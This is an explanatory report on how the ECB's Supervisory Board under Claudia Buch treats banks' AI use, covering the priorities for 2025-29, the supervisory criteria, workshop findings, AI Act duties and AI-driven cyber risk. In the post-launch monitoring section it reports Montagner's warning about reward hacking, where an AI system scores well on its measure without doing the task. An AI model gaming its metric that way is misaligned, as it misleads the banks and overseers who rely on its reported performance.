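# Claudia Buch on banks' digital transformation and AI as an ECB supervisory priority

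## How the ECB's supervisory priorities work and where AI stands in them

Claudia Buch is a German economist who has chaired the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB) since January 2024. Before that, Buch was vice-president of the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, for almost ten years. Earlier, Buch was a professor of economics and head of the Halle Institute for Economic Research.

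The Supervisory Board plans and carries out the ECB's supervision of banks, a task separate from setting interest rates. Every year it publishes its supervisory priorities, a three-year plan setting out which weaknesses in banks supervisors will work on. In December 2024, in its first plan under Buch, the Board made banks' digital transformation one of three priorities for 2025-27 and named AI among the technologies concerned. The ECB had already been assessing the risks of digitalisation for some years. AI has stayed in the plan since then, but its place has changed.

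### Whom the ECB supervises, and with what tools

ECB Banking Supervision directly supervises the euro area's significant institutions, which are banks that qualify by their size or importance. There were about 110 in July 2026. National authorities supervise the smaller banks. Each significant institution has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national supervisors who follow that bank through the year.

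Each year, supervisors score each bank's business model, governance and risks in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), then set its requirements. Some are amounts of capital, and others are qualitative measures, which are instructions to fix something, such as the way a bank gathers and reports data on its risks. The 2026 round covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). Supervisors left the overall requirement and guidance for banks' highest-quality capital almost unchanged, at 11.3% of risk-weighted assets for 2027, and imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks, according to trend.at's *EZB* (2026). A third of those measures concerned credit risk, and 12% concerned operational risk, which includes IT failures and cyberattacks.

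An on-site inspection goes deeper than the yearly review. Inspectors set the scope and timetable in advance, work at the bank's premises, and finish with written findings that the bank must remedy.

Two EU laws matter for banks' use of AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their IT risk, report serious incidents, test their defences and control their dependence on third-party providers of technology such as cloud computing, software or AI models. The AI Act regulates AI according to its use and puts stricter duties on uses classed as high-risk, including scoring individuals' creditworthiness. ECB supervisors check banks' compliance with DORA, while the AI Act is enforced mainly by national market surveillance authorities.

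### From risk assessment to work programme

Supervisors start their planning by assessing the main risks and vulnerabilities of the banks they supervise. They draw on the latest SREP results and on how far banks have dealt with the previous years' priorities. In the 2024 SREP, for example, operational risk had the worst average score of any area, mostly because of IT. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2025-27* cites that result as a reason for more work on cybersecurity and outsourcing.

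The Supervisory Board then chooses a few broad priorities. Under each priority it places one or more prioritised vulnerabilities, which are specific weaknesses in banks. Each vulnerability has a strategic objective for banks and a work programme listing what supervisors will do about it.

Each bank's Joint Supervisory Team adapts the plan to that bank. It weighs each risk against the bank's weaknesses and draws up a Supervisory Examination Programme, which the bank receives at the start of the yearly cycle. Riskier banks get more intense supervision. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* describes the main instruments. A thematic review compares practices across most supervised banks, while a targeted review covers a narrower set of issues at fewer banks. Deep dives usually examine a concern that a Joint Supervisory Team has identified itself. Supervisors also carry out on-site inspections,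 and the results of all this work feed into the next SREP.

The ECB calls its general method "risk identification-risk remediation". Supervisors first review what banks do and benchmark them against one another. They then judge which findings are material and ask the banks to address them, on a timetable they discuss with the banks. If a bank departs from the timetable, the ECB may take binding measures and may then use its enforcement and sanction powers. The kind of activity in a work programme is therefore a fair guide to how far supervisors have got with a subject. Workshops and data collection help them identify risks, and follow-up on known findings comes later, during remediation.

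The Board reviews the plan every year, so the three-year periods overlap. The ECB published the 2026-28 priorities in November 2025, when the 2025-27 period had more than two years left. It can also adjust its priorities between reviews if the risks change.

The priorities guide how supervisors spend their time, show banks what to expect, and help national supervisors plan their work on smaller banks. They are not law, although some refer to legal obligations. In the 2025-27 plan, for example, the ECB wrote that banks should "comply with the legal requirements" of DORA on cybersecurity and outsourcing. It also wrote that they should "strengthen" their digitalisation strategies, but no statute defines how strong those strategies must be.

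The ECB can still make an expectation binding on a particular bank. The best precedent in the same plan is climate risk, where the ECB had given banks until March 2023 to assess how material climate-related and environmental risks were for them. Most made significant efforts to meet the deadline. The ECB issued binding decisions to those that did not, with possible periodic penalty payments if they missed a further date. The 2025-27 plan sets no comparable deadline for AI, but supervisors can issue the same kind of decision if they find a material weakness in how a bank manages AI.

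### Priority 3 of the 2025-27 cycle

Priority 1 for 2025-27 concerned banks' ability to withstand macro-financial threats and geopolitical shocks. Priority 2 was to fix shortcomings that supervisors had already found in the management of climate risk and in risk data. Priority 3 was for banks to strengthen their digitalisation strategies and tackle the challenges of new technologies.

Priority 3 had one prioritised vulnerability, "Deficiencies in digital transformation strategies". Its strategic objective was that banks should strengthen these strategies, and their plans for executing them, to properly mitigate the underlying risks, including those from "new/advanced technologies such as cloud services and AI". AI is one of two examples in that objective, but the introduction to the priority gives it more weight. There the ECB cited the emergence of generative AI (AI that produces text, code,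 images or other content on request) and the strong increase in banks' use of AI as reasons for a structured approach.

The work programme had two items:

- targeted activities on how banks' digital activities affect their business models and strategies, and on the risks of innovative technologies
- targeted on-site inspections of digital transformation, covering both the IT side and the business-model side of banks' strategies

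In July 2024 ECB Banking Supervision published a report with assessment criteria and good practices for digitalisation. Supervisors planned to build on it by reviewing key technologies, uses and business lines, and to follow an established escalation procedure where they found problems.

Cybersecurity and IT outsourcing were a separate prioritised vulnerability under Priority 1, not Priority 3, with a longer work programme that included follow-up on a 2024 cyber stress test. A bank's plans for using AI still come under one heading and its exposure to attacks and outside suppliers under another, even when both involve the same AI model.

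When the ECB set out Priority 3, banks were reporting record profits, mainly because interest rates had risen from very low levels and widened the margin between what banks earn on loans and what they pay on deposits. Their costs had also fallen relative to their income. But the ECB attributed most of this to conditions outside the banks' control and thought the structural problems in their business models remained unsolved. It concluded that banks "may be encouraged to leverage these windfall profits" to advance digitalisation and operational resilience.

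The reasoning is sound enough, since it is better to spend income that may not last on a lasting problem than to treat it as proof that the problem has gone. But the advice is weak as supervision, because "may be encouraged" sets no amount or date, and the work programme includes no measure of whether banks followed it. Shareholders also have a claim on the money. In November 2026 Buch told euro area finance ministers that banks were paying out around half of their profits as dividends or share buybacks, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). A large part of the profits therefore did not go to technology, but this does not show that banks underinvested in it, because some technology spending is deducted before profit is calculated.

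### Did the 2026-28 cycle demote AI?

In November 2025 the Board cut the number of priorities from three to two. Priority 1 for 2026-28 is resilience to geopolitical risks and macro-financial uncertainties, and Priority 2 is operational resilience and IT capabilities. Digitalisation, previously a priority of its own, now appears at the end of the chapter on Priority 2, as a "medium to long-term priority strategy" on banks' digital and, in particular, AI-related strategies, governance and risk management.

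The missing number proves little, because the ECB rearranged the whole plan. The old Priority 2, on known shortcomings, also disappeared, and its contents were split between the new priorities, with climate risk in Priority 1 and risk data in Priority 2. The labels are better evidence. Of the five "prioritised vulnerabilities" in the 2025-27 plan, only digital transformation lost that label in the 2026-28 plan, while the other four have recognisable successors that carry it. The fifth prioritised vulnerability is now banks' capital levels and their application of new EU capital rules.

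The activities changed too. For 2026-28 the ECB listed workshops with selected banks on their generative AI applications, and cooperation with the European Banking Authority and the authorities responsible for the AI Act. The list no longer includes on-site inspections of digital transformation. For cybersecurity and suppliers, the same chapter lists two inspection campaigns, a targeted review of how banks manage changes to their IT systems, and penetration tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. The two lists strongly suggest that supervisors considered cybersecurity and suppliers more urgent than AI in 2026.

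There is also considerable evidence that AI has not been demoted. It had been an example in a subordinate clause, and now it is in the title. The 2025-27 objective covered strategies and their execution, while the new one also expects banks that use AI for efficiency and innovation to reflect both the opportunities and the risks in their strategies, and to set up robust governance and risk controls. Elsewhere in Priority 2, the ECB warned that banks could open critical weaknesses in their systems if they underestimate the security risks of AI applications before deploying them, and it described good risk data as a condition for making use of AI. In the introduction to Priority 2, the ECB says that supervisors will "gradually step up" their engagement with banks on new technologies.

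Elsewhere, the ECB treats the AI strategy as a full part of the priority. In a summary of the same cycle, it wrote that the aim of strengthening operational resilience "covers banks' digital strategies, governance and risk management practices". The 2026-28 plan at one point calls the AI strategy "this priority".

On balance, the change widened the subject and moved AI to its centre, but lowered the subject's formal rank and the intensity of supervision that banks could expect in the near term. The ECB's method explains why it did both. Generative AI had gone back to risk identification, while cybersecurity was well into remediation. Supervisors had collected data on AI from banks in 2025, and their reviews and inspections in 2024-25 had confirmed that its use was growing quickly, but they had not yet settled which applications were material for a bank's safety. The ECB said the new work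 was meant to form a view on the materiality and risks of banks' AI applications, "setting the stage for future reviews".

The weakness of this arrangement is that it is slow, because a medium to long-term strategy suits a technology that changes over several years, whereas AI was changing within months.

### AI in the 2027-29 cycle

The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on 19 November 2026, the same day as the SREP results. In the headline of its press release, the ECB (2026) described the priorities as focused on "banks' financial and operational resilience" and did not mention AI. Financial and operational resilience were also the two themes in 2026-28, so the basic structure has probably carried over.

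Events in the preceding months suggest that the emphasis is now on operational resilience. In the overview for finance ministers, dated ten days before the new priorities, Buch described digital innovation and AI as "central at the current juncture" for judging the state of European banks. The most concrete supervisory action in that text concerns cyberattacks. Frontier AI models, the most capable general models available, make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems, and the ECB had asked all the banks it supervises to submit action plans on this risk by the end of October 2026. The ECB reported that supervisors were assessing the plans in November. The work programme for 2026-28 had contained no such exercise. Concerns about operational resilience moved AI up the agenda in the middle of a cycle, and the ECB went from holding workshops with a few banks to requiring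 plans from all the banks it supervises.

Supervisors found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of banks in 2026, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). Because these SREP results feed directly into the choice of priorities, they also make it very likely that AI as a cyber threat will rank high for 2027-29.

The status of banks' own use of AI is harder to infer. A headline about operational resilience could equally well accompany a separate long-term strategy for AI, like the one for 2026-28, or AI's return as a prioritised vulnerability. The label would matter less to banks than the work programme under it. Reviews or inspections of AI applications would mean that supervisors had finished the stocktaking they began in 2025 and were ready to ask individual banks for changes.

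## Why Buch treats AI as both an opportunity and a risk for banks

Buch argues that banks need AI to stay competitive, because it can do or speed up much of their staff's work. She also argues that AI can weaken banks, because they can make mistakes with it, attackers can use it, suppliers can fail, and borrowers in the AI industry can default. Competitiveness matters to supervisors as well, because a bank that falls behind its competitors eventually stops earning the profits that protect it against losses.

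Buch came to this position gradually. In early 2024, she mentioned AI only in passing in a speech about digitalisation. By November 2026, it was in the first sentence of her overview for euro area finance ministers.

### How the argument developed, 2024-26

In *Digital Finance* (2024), a speech at a Bundesbank symposium that March, Buch said that digitalisation and AI could fundamentally affect what banks do, including their core skill of judging borrowers about whom outsiders know little. Large technology companies and start-ups were already competing with banks, and Buch thought data from online commerce and social media might become an advantage in finance.

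Buch left open whether this makes banks safer or riskier. Strong competition can squeeze margins and tempt banks into riskier business, while weak competition lets banks charge higher interest rates, which may lead borrowers to choose riskier projects. She was more definite about two dangers, cyberattacks and dependence on a limited number of technology providers, but traced them to digitalisation in general. She also argued that banking rules should be neutral between technologies, because supervisors do not know better than the market which ones work best.

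Two speeches in 2025 added little on banks' own use of AI. In *Financial stability, supervision and regulation*, Buch (2025) predicted that AI would probably accelerate changes already under way in finance, then spoke mostly about AI as a tool for supervisors. One such tool, Athena, retrieves information for supervisors' daily work. In *Evidence-based supervision*, a December speech, Buch (2025) again presented AI mainly as a help to supervisors, although the conference was about technological innovation in finance. When Buch outlined the new 2026-28 priorities in that speech, she singled out banks' risk data rather than their AI strategies. Both speeches mainly added an argument against deregulation, which later became part of the case on AI and competitiveness.

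Buch put more emphasis on the risks of AI in 2026. Replying on 25 June to a question from Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, about the risks of advanced AI to financial stability, Buch (2026) wrote that a new generation of models could make systemic cyber incidents more likely, because attackers may find and exploit weaknesses faster and at lower cost. Buch also returned to the dependence on a few providers, this time focusing on AI, and warned that it could make existing weaknesses worse if many firms share models, data, cloud services or suppliers. In the letter, Buch calls the risks of banks' AI use "a key element" of the 2026-28 priorities, a much stronger description than Buch gave the previous December. Parliament also questions Buch in person, most recently on 1 December 2026, at a session that the ECB published as *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary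 Affairs* (2026).

In September 2026 Buch gave a keynote to foreign bankers in Amsterdam, the ECB's *Digital innovation* (2026), whose title raises the question of whether such innovation is a "hindrance or booster for banks' business models". In the ECB's November overview, Buch answered that it can be both, a driver of competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability. The overview added a concern about the rising debts of AI companies.

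Buch offered less evidence for the opportunity than for the risks. She wrote that banks could automate or augment many of their tasks, but cited only a World Economic Forum white paper for this and gave no figure for how much banks save or earn by using AI.

### How many banks use AI

The ECB's adoption figures come from data on innovative technologies that its supervisors collect every year from the large banks they supervise. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI's impact on banking* that these data showed a strong increase in AI use cases between 2023 and 2024, including in credit scoring and fraud detection. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (February 2026), Pedro Machado, one of the ECB's representatives on the Supervisory Board, put the share of large banks using AI "in some form" at more than 85%.

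By September, Buch was reporting that more than 90% of supervised banks used AI tools and that 85% used generative AI. Machado's figure is also 85%, but it covers AI of any kind.

Banks are far ahead of most companies in adopting AI. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in Weistroffer's ECB research, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (2026). The comparison is rough because surveys define AI differently and Eurostat's figure also covers much smaller firms. EconoTimes reported on Weistroffer's research in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

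These shares count every bank that uses AI at all, so a bank that lets staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts the same as one that scores most of its loan applicants with machine learning. They do not show how many decisions depend on AI, how much of its output people check, which companies supply the models, or whether the bank could carry on without them. The shares are also already close to 100%, so they will barely move even if reliance on AI doubles. Among about 110 banks, a rise of five percentage points is five or six banks.

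Machado considered the depth of AI use more important than the number of uses. Supervisors had traditionally looked at AI in credit risk, fraud detection and transaction monitoring. Banks were now also using it in IT operations, including writing code, in legal and document analysis, and in customer support. Machado concluded that AI was becoming part of banks' daily operations and was no longer limited to specialist modelling teams. This wider use is a better argument for supervisory attention than the 90% figure, but Machado gave no measure of it.

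### How AI can cause losses or outages at banks

Buch says little about the danger of AI errors within a bank, and Machado gives the fullest account. If a bank trains a credit model on past loans and the data contain old biases, or borrowers' behaviour has since changed, the model may rate a whole group of borrowers as safer than they are. The bank then charges them too little, lends them too much, and discovers the error when they default. Machado pointed out that bias is therefore a safety issue for banks as well as a fairness issue. Staff are also less likely to catch such an error if they cannot explain what drives the model's results.

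Banks often depend on a few large companies for generative AI, run it on rented cloud infrastructure, and cannot fully inspect the underlying model. Machado warned that they may find it hard to switch providers. A bank can also lose access without any technical failure. ECB president Christine Lagarde described such a case in a speech reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In June 2026 a US export-control directive on two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. One model became available again weeks later, but the other remained limited to organisations the US administration had vetted. A bank that had checked only its supplier's finances and security would have missed this risk.

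AI risks could become systemic if many banks rely on the same models or suppliers. In the letter to De Masi, Buch described two ways this could happen. A widely used tool could fail at many firms at once, or a provider could become "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that governments would feel forced to rescue it. The prospect of a rescue gives the provider less reason to be careful. According to EconoTimes, the ECB research found common risks even where institutions used AI for different tasks.

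Similar models can also cause harm when they work as designed. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, have warned that firms with similar models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price movements. The danger grows as firms give AI more discretion, but they have given it little so far. Lagarde cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

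AI could make cyberattacks easier, which endangers banks whether or not they use AI themselves. Buch argues that if a model can do work that once needed a skilled team, more people can attack more targets. Frank Elderson of the ECB's Executive Board made the same point in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*. Lagarde offered some evidence, saying that the latest models completed every step of a simulated 32-step cyberattack, which models from late 2025 had only partly managed. The ESRB warned that the time between a first attack on a weakness and its widespread automated exploitation could shrink from weeks to hours. The ECB has responded more demandingly to this danger than to the others, asking every supervised bank for action plans.

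AI companies are borrowing heavily, and their lenders lose money if the expected revenue does not arrive. In the November overview, Buch described supervised banks' role in directly funding these firms as relatively minor. The ECB estimated AI-related lending at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of euro area banks' total committed corporate exposures.

The estimate uses industry codes for data centres, semiconductors and software. It leaves out data centres that statisticians classify as real estate, as well as indirect lending, including loans through special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to hold a project's assets and debts. Both omissions make the figure too low, and one would expect both to affect large data centres. But the codes for software development probably also include many firms that have little to do with AI. The figure therefore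 gives a rough idea of direct lending but is a poor measure of total exposure.

Buch acknowledged the indirect links and wrote that European banks "would not be immune" if the risks materialised. Banks have close ties to investment funds and other non-bank lenders, and a fall in markets would also affect banks. Supervisors seem to have raised the matter with banks early in 2026. PYMNTS's *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders' Risks From AI* relayed a Bloomberg report that at least one bank took ECB workshops on AI as a signal to lend carefully to sectors such as data centres.

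### Can a supervisor of individual banks deal with shared dependence?

One objection to handling this through bank supervision is that supervisors assess banks one at a time, while shared dependence arises from the choices of many banks together. If thirty banks each pick the same AI provider because it is the most reliable, each decision may be sensible and pass a supervisor's review, yet a single outage would hit all thirty. Exit plans help less than they seem to, because the alternative provider may not have the capacity if all thirty banks try to move to it at once.

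Buch's letter to De Masi contains a reply in three parts:

- **Oversight of critical providers.** Under DORA, EU authorities can oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector, so supervision does not stop at the bank. Buch wrote that this oversight had already helped to identify weaknesses.
- **Monitoring with other authorities.** The ECB follows AI risks across the financial system together with national, European and international bodies. It also encourages banks to test themselves against a common scenario of AI-driven cyber threats, prepared under the EU's framework for coordinating responses to systemic cyber incidents.
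- **Restraint with macroprudential tools.** These are measures aimed at the whole financial system, such as extra capital requirements for all banks. Buch reported that the authorities responsible for them had so far judged that the available tools "would not be the most adequate response to cyber risk".

The first part is the most important, because only action on the provider can reduce the risk at its source. Buch made a related point in her 2024 speech *Digital Finance*, calling for bank supervisors to work with competition authorities on the market power of technology suppliers. Monitoring and common expectations for banks are useful, but neither makes any bank less dependent on its providers. The EU's financial supervisory authorities were preparing such expectations with national authorities in July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB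 writes to significant institutions* (2026).

The judgement on macroprudential tools is convincing for cyber risk, because extra capital absorbs losses but does not restore a payment system or repair software. However, De Masi had asked about AI and financial stability in general, and the argument does not apply to every AI risk. If many banks used similar models that underestimated the same borrowers' risk, they would suffer ordinary loan losses, which extra capital is meant to absorb.

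The objection is therefore partly right. Bank supervisors can limit the damage by making each bank prepare to lose a provider, and they can collect data from all banks to see where dependence overlaps. But they can do little about the concentration itself. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's own research similarly recommended closer oversight of the most important providers, fuller information on how firms use AI, and changes to market safeguards and to what supervisors can do.

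### Competitiveness and simpler rules

If banks need AI to compete, they can argue that supervisors should make it easier to adopt. Buch agrees to the extent that this means removing unnecessary complexity. In the November overview, she welcomed the European Commission's communication on the competitiveness of EU banks as an opportunity to integrate markets, streamline regulation and make it easier for banks to expand digital business models. Integration matters because a digital service costs a lot to develop but little to offer to additional customers, so a bank gains from selling it across the euro area.

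In the December 2025 speech, Buch rejected both deregulation and "de-supervision" and called resilience and growth "two sides of the same coin". The best evidence that the two go together is in the September speech, where she cited a review of studies on capital requirements. The review found that a capital ratio one percentage point higher was associated with loan growth about 0.4 percentage points higher on average, though results varied considerably between studies. Buch acknowledged that stricter requirements may hold back lending while banks are still building up capital.

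That evidence is relevant to capital rules, but it does not show what rules on IT and outside suppliers cost banks, or whether those rules slow AI adoption. For AI, the case rests more on reasoning than on data. Patrick Montagner, another ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, argued in a speech the ECB published in February 2026 that regulation enables innovation by giving banks a common language for managing connected risks such as cybersecurity, AI and dependence on suppliers.

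Banks appear fairly relaxed about the risks. Machado reported on workshops with banks that use AI in credit risk and fraud detection. Many considered themselves well equipped to benefit from the technology and manage it prudently, citing their existing controls and long experience of validating models. Machado agreed that this experience was a real asset but said that AI also brings changes that banks cannot handle simply by expanding their existing frameworks. The banks' confidence is weak evidence that their controls work, because these banks were already using AI and were talking to their own supervisor.

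## What banks must show on AI, and how supervisors check it

When ECB supervisors assess banks' use of AI, they start from 14 criteria that apply to digital projects of every kind. The ECB has no separate rulebook for AI. The criteria first appeared in the ECB's *Digitalisation* (2024). The ECB drew them up after surveying all significant institutions in 2022, reviewing how 21 banks steered their digital projects, and carrying out ten on-site inspections. AI comes up only in the accompanying examples of what some banks do, not in the criteria themselves.

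### Law, expectations and examples

The law comes mainly from two EU texts, the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) and DORA. The CRD, which member states have written into national law, requires banks to have robust governance, clear lines of responsibility and effective processes for managing risk. DORA applies directly. Both cover a bank's AI systems, though neither is specifically about AI.

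The 14 criteria are supervisory expectations that set out how the ECB interprets banks' general legal duties for digital projects. Each is a question, such as whether the bank understands why it missed a target. A bank that departs from a criterion has not automatically broken the law, but it can expect supervisors to raise the difference, and a serious gap may also breach the legal duty behind the criterion.

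The examples, which the ECB calls "sound practices", are things supervisors saw at particular banks. No bank has to copy them.

The ECB's wording can blur these distinctions. In its 2026-28 priorities, the ECB wrote that banks using AI "shall have strategies" that reflect the technology's opportunities and risks. This is an expectation, although it is worded like a statute.

### Strategy

The ECB expects a bank to study how technology, competitors and customers are changing, and then to decide whether it needs a digital strategy, which no law requires. The bank may decide against having one, but the records of its management body (the board and top executives) should show that they considered the question.

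A bank that adopts a strategy should state its aims and, where possible, set profit targets for the main projects. It needs a multi-year budget, with reasons for each allocation and a way to change it. It also needs a plan with milestones and named responsibilities. It should measure financial and other results, and revise the strategy when it misses important targets.

One bank in the report calculates a "digital dividend", which is the revenue from products it sells digitally minus the cost of building and maintaining its digital projects. This measure is better than counting app downloads, but it overstates the benefit if many of those customers would otherwise have bought the same product in a branch. Another bank estimates the economic contribution it expects from each use of data and AI.

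### Governance

Under the CRD, the management body has ultimate responsibility for the bank, and its members must together know enough to understand the bank's main risks. Its non-executive members must challenge the executives. The ECB interprets these duties as also covering digital projects, so a bank risks breaching the CRD if nobody on its management body understands its technology.

The ECB expects either one executive, a senior manager who reports to the executives, or a central body to coordinate digital projects across the group. Subsidiaries and business lines should report progress and problems upwards, and non-executives should put digital topics on the agenda themselves. The internal control functions (risk management, compliance and internal audit) should have a strong role in setting the strategy and approving new products, while staying independent of the people who want to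 launch them. Pay and other incentives for staff on digital projects should take account of the effect on the bank's controls.

Some banks go further and give control functions a veto over the strategy. Others let employees try an internal chatbot so that they learn its limits.

### Risk management

The CRD requires banks to identify, manage, monitor and report their risks, and requires the management body to approve and review the policies for doing so. Under DORA, a bank must examine whether it depends too heavily on particular technology suppliers, and it remains responsible for complying with financial law when a supplier does the work.

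Under the criteria, a bank should assess a digital project's effect on all risks, including credit and liquidity risk, not only IT risk, both before and during the project. It should know where its data come from and who is responsible for their quality. It should also check whether its existing risk models still work, because people who apply for a loan by phone may not behave like those who visit a branch.

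The bank should then add measures and limits to its risk appetite framework, its statement of how much of each risk it accepts. Some of the limits should trigger action when the bank reaches them. Some banks, for example, cap the share of critical applications that run on external services.

The ECB lists third-party providers under governance, but it mostly asks for risk management. Banks should track every critical dependency, including those on their suppliers' own suppliers and those that do not legally count as outsourcing. They should also assess whether they need a realistic exit plan.

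### What the ECB has added for AI

Most of the detail on AI comes from two speeches in February 2026. They are not law or formal guidance, but they are a good indication of what supervisors will ask.

Pedro Machado tied AI strategy to the 2024 criteria, saying that a bank should be able to explain where AI creates value, how it supports the business model and how the bank manages the risks. Machado said that ambition is "not a red flag", but that an unclear strategy or a poor analysis of costs and benefits is. Patrick Montagner was perhaps keener on investment. *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* (Montagner, 2026) suggested that the greatest risk to European banks may be the innovations they fail to pursue, and cited internal ECB analysis in which banks that invested more in digitalisation had both higher costs and higher profits. This is a correlation, which could also arise because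 profitable banks can afford to invest more.

Supervisors kept finding responsibility for AI divided between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, with nobody clearly accountable. This was Machado's main complaint about governance. Machado wanted risk staff who are independent of the business to assess important AI uses before launch, and wanted monitoring afterwards that lets senior managers keep control.

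Machado also set a practical test for explainability. Those who use a model's results must understand what drives them, and risk managers must be able to challenge the results, internal auditors to review them independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for them. Documentation that only the developers can follow would not be enough.

Both speakers stressed checks after launch. Machado gave the usual reason, that data change and a model's performance drifts. Montagner added "reward hacking", in which an AI system scores well on the measure set for it without doing the task. For instance, a fraud detector judged by how few false alarms it raises could score well by raising hardly any alarms. Montagner cited research by the AI company Anthropic and concluded that banks cannot rely on initial testing. The warning matters most for generative AI that carries out tasks. It matters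 less for the credit models that banks mostly use, which are often based on decision trees and do not keep learning once in service, although any bank can choose a bad measure.

On suppliers, Machado pointed to the ECB's July 2025 guide on cloud outsourcing, which explains how the ECB expects banks to apply DORA. DORA already requires banks to analyse the risks before they sign a contract. Machado urged banks to rely less on cloud companies' proprietary technology and to test their fallback options.

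### Credit scoring and the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category covers credit scoring of individuals but not of companies, and the Act expressly exempts AI that detects financial fraud. A firm's duties depend on its role. The provider, which develops the system, must among other things manage its risks, control the quality of its training data and document how it works. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. A bank that builds and uses its own model to score individuals has both sets of duties.

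The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025*, a set of slides from November 2025, gives August 2026 as the date when most provisions of the AI Act take effect for new AI systems and for significant changes to existing ones. That same month, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. Banks should check the Act's current text before relying on the August 2026 date.

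Singh and colleagues noted that it was still unclear whether the Act treats logistic regression as AI. Lenders have used this simple statistical method for decades, so the answer could determine whether many ordinary scorecards count as high-risk systems.

National market surveillance authorities, not the ECB, assess compliance with the Act. They check whether a system respects the rights and safety of the people it affects, while ECB supervisors check whether it endangers the bank, so a bank could satisfy one authority and fail with the other. If a model wrongly rejected many applicants from one district, the market surveillance authority would be concerned about those applicants, and the ECB would want to know whether the same fault also made the bank misjudge its losses. Montagner said that the Act offers an opportunity for closer coordination between the two sides, and Machado said that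 the ECB is following how the national authorities and the European Banking Authority share information.

### How supervisors check

The first check is the dialogue between a bank and its Joint Supervisory Team. The ECB published the 2024 criteria partly to inform this dialogue, and the team discusses with the bank any practice that differs from the criteria. A board that debated an AI project but kept no record will struggle to prove it to the team.

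In targeted reviews, supervisors ask several banks similar questions so they can see whether one bank's weak answer is unusual. Whether a bank is included depends partly on how much risk its supervisory team is willing to tolerate there.

The ECB ran a series of learning workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection in 2025, with no follow-up aimed at individual banks. Another series, on generative AI, was under way in February 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). Its results do not appear to be public.

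On-site inspections go further, because inspectors can compare a bank's documents with what its staff do. In 2025 inspectors examined digital transformation, including the AI that supports it, for the fourth year in a row. The Joint Supervisory Team helps plan an inspection and prepare the recommendations, then follows up on how the bank fixes the problems found.

A bank does not have to go through these stages in order, and supervisors may inspect it without holding a workshop first. Material findings from any source are subject to the usual deadlines and escalation, and can also affect the bank's capital requirement through the SREP.

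Supervisors use AI and other analytical software themselves. PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors* mentions 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users, including one that draws network diagrams of relationships in data.

### What the workshops and inspections found

The 2025 workshops covered 13 banks from nine countries, in meetings of three to four hours between May and August. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. According to the ECB, the first group made up about 67% of all significant institutions with AI credit scoring in live use, and the second about 26% of those with AI fraud detection. That implies about 15 significant institutions used AI to score credit and just under 40 used it to detect fraud, far fewer than the share of banks using AI in some form might suggest.

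The banks described a fairly cautious use of AI. None used generative AI for either purpose, and none let a model keep learning after launch. Nine had built their credit-scoring models in-house, although banks often ran their models on an outside company's cloud. The banks reported more accurate credit decisions, lower fraud losses and fewer false alarms.

Their controls were less impressive:

- **Suppliers.** Of eight banks that answered the question for credit scoring, three had not assessed their dependence on external providers. For fraud detection it was two out of eight.
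- **Human oversight.** Most banks said that people made or reviewed the important decisions, though they often automated small retail loans. But in some cases the "human in the loop" only explained a decision to customers who asked.
- **Explainability.** Six banks called their credit-scoring AI fully explainable and three called it partially explainable. They did not agree on what the word meant.
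- **Data.** Only a few banks effectively applied their data standards in practice and adapted them to AI.
- **Failure.** Few had explicit fallback procedures in case an AI system failed.

About half of the banks had set up dedicated AI policies or committees. The ECB noted that nobody had yet measured how well the new arrangements worked.

These results are self-reported by a small sample of banks that had already adopted AI, and the ECB presented them as observations, not as a supervisory assessment. The favourable answers should therefore be treated with some caution. The unfavourable ones are more credible, because a bank that has assessed its suppliers has little reason to tell its supervisor that it hasn't.

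The ECB has published much less on what inspectors found. The clearest finding comes from Singh and colleagues, who wrote that banks in the workshops struggled to quantify the benefits of AI, and that inspections had repeatedly found the same weakness in how banks monitor the financial effect of digital projects. This matters for supervision because a bank that cannot tell whether an AI project pays off has no sound basis for expanding or closing it.

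### An invented example

Suppose a medium-sized bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and uses it for consumer loans of up to €15,000. The software company runs the model on a large cloud service. Under the AI Act, the software company is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer. Buying the model does not reduce the bank's responsibility to its supervisors.

| Head | Evidence the bank should hold | A failure a supervisor could find |
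|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A decision paper explaining why the bank is buying the model; a budget that includes supplier fees, checking and exit; targets for cost, speed and defaults | The bank tracks only how fast it approves loans, so it cannot tell whether the model makes or loses money |
| Governance | One accountable executive; minutes showing that non-executives questioned the plan; an independent risk assessment from before launch; rules for overruling the model | The lending department thinks IT owns the model, IT thinks the supplier does, and nobody has the authority to switch it off |
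| Risk management | Tests on the bank's own customers; monthly comparison of predicted and actual defaults, with a limit that triggers action; a map of the supplier's subcontractors; a tested fallback | The supplier trained the model mainly on salaried employees, and the bank never tested it on the self-employed |

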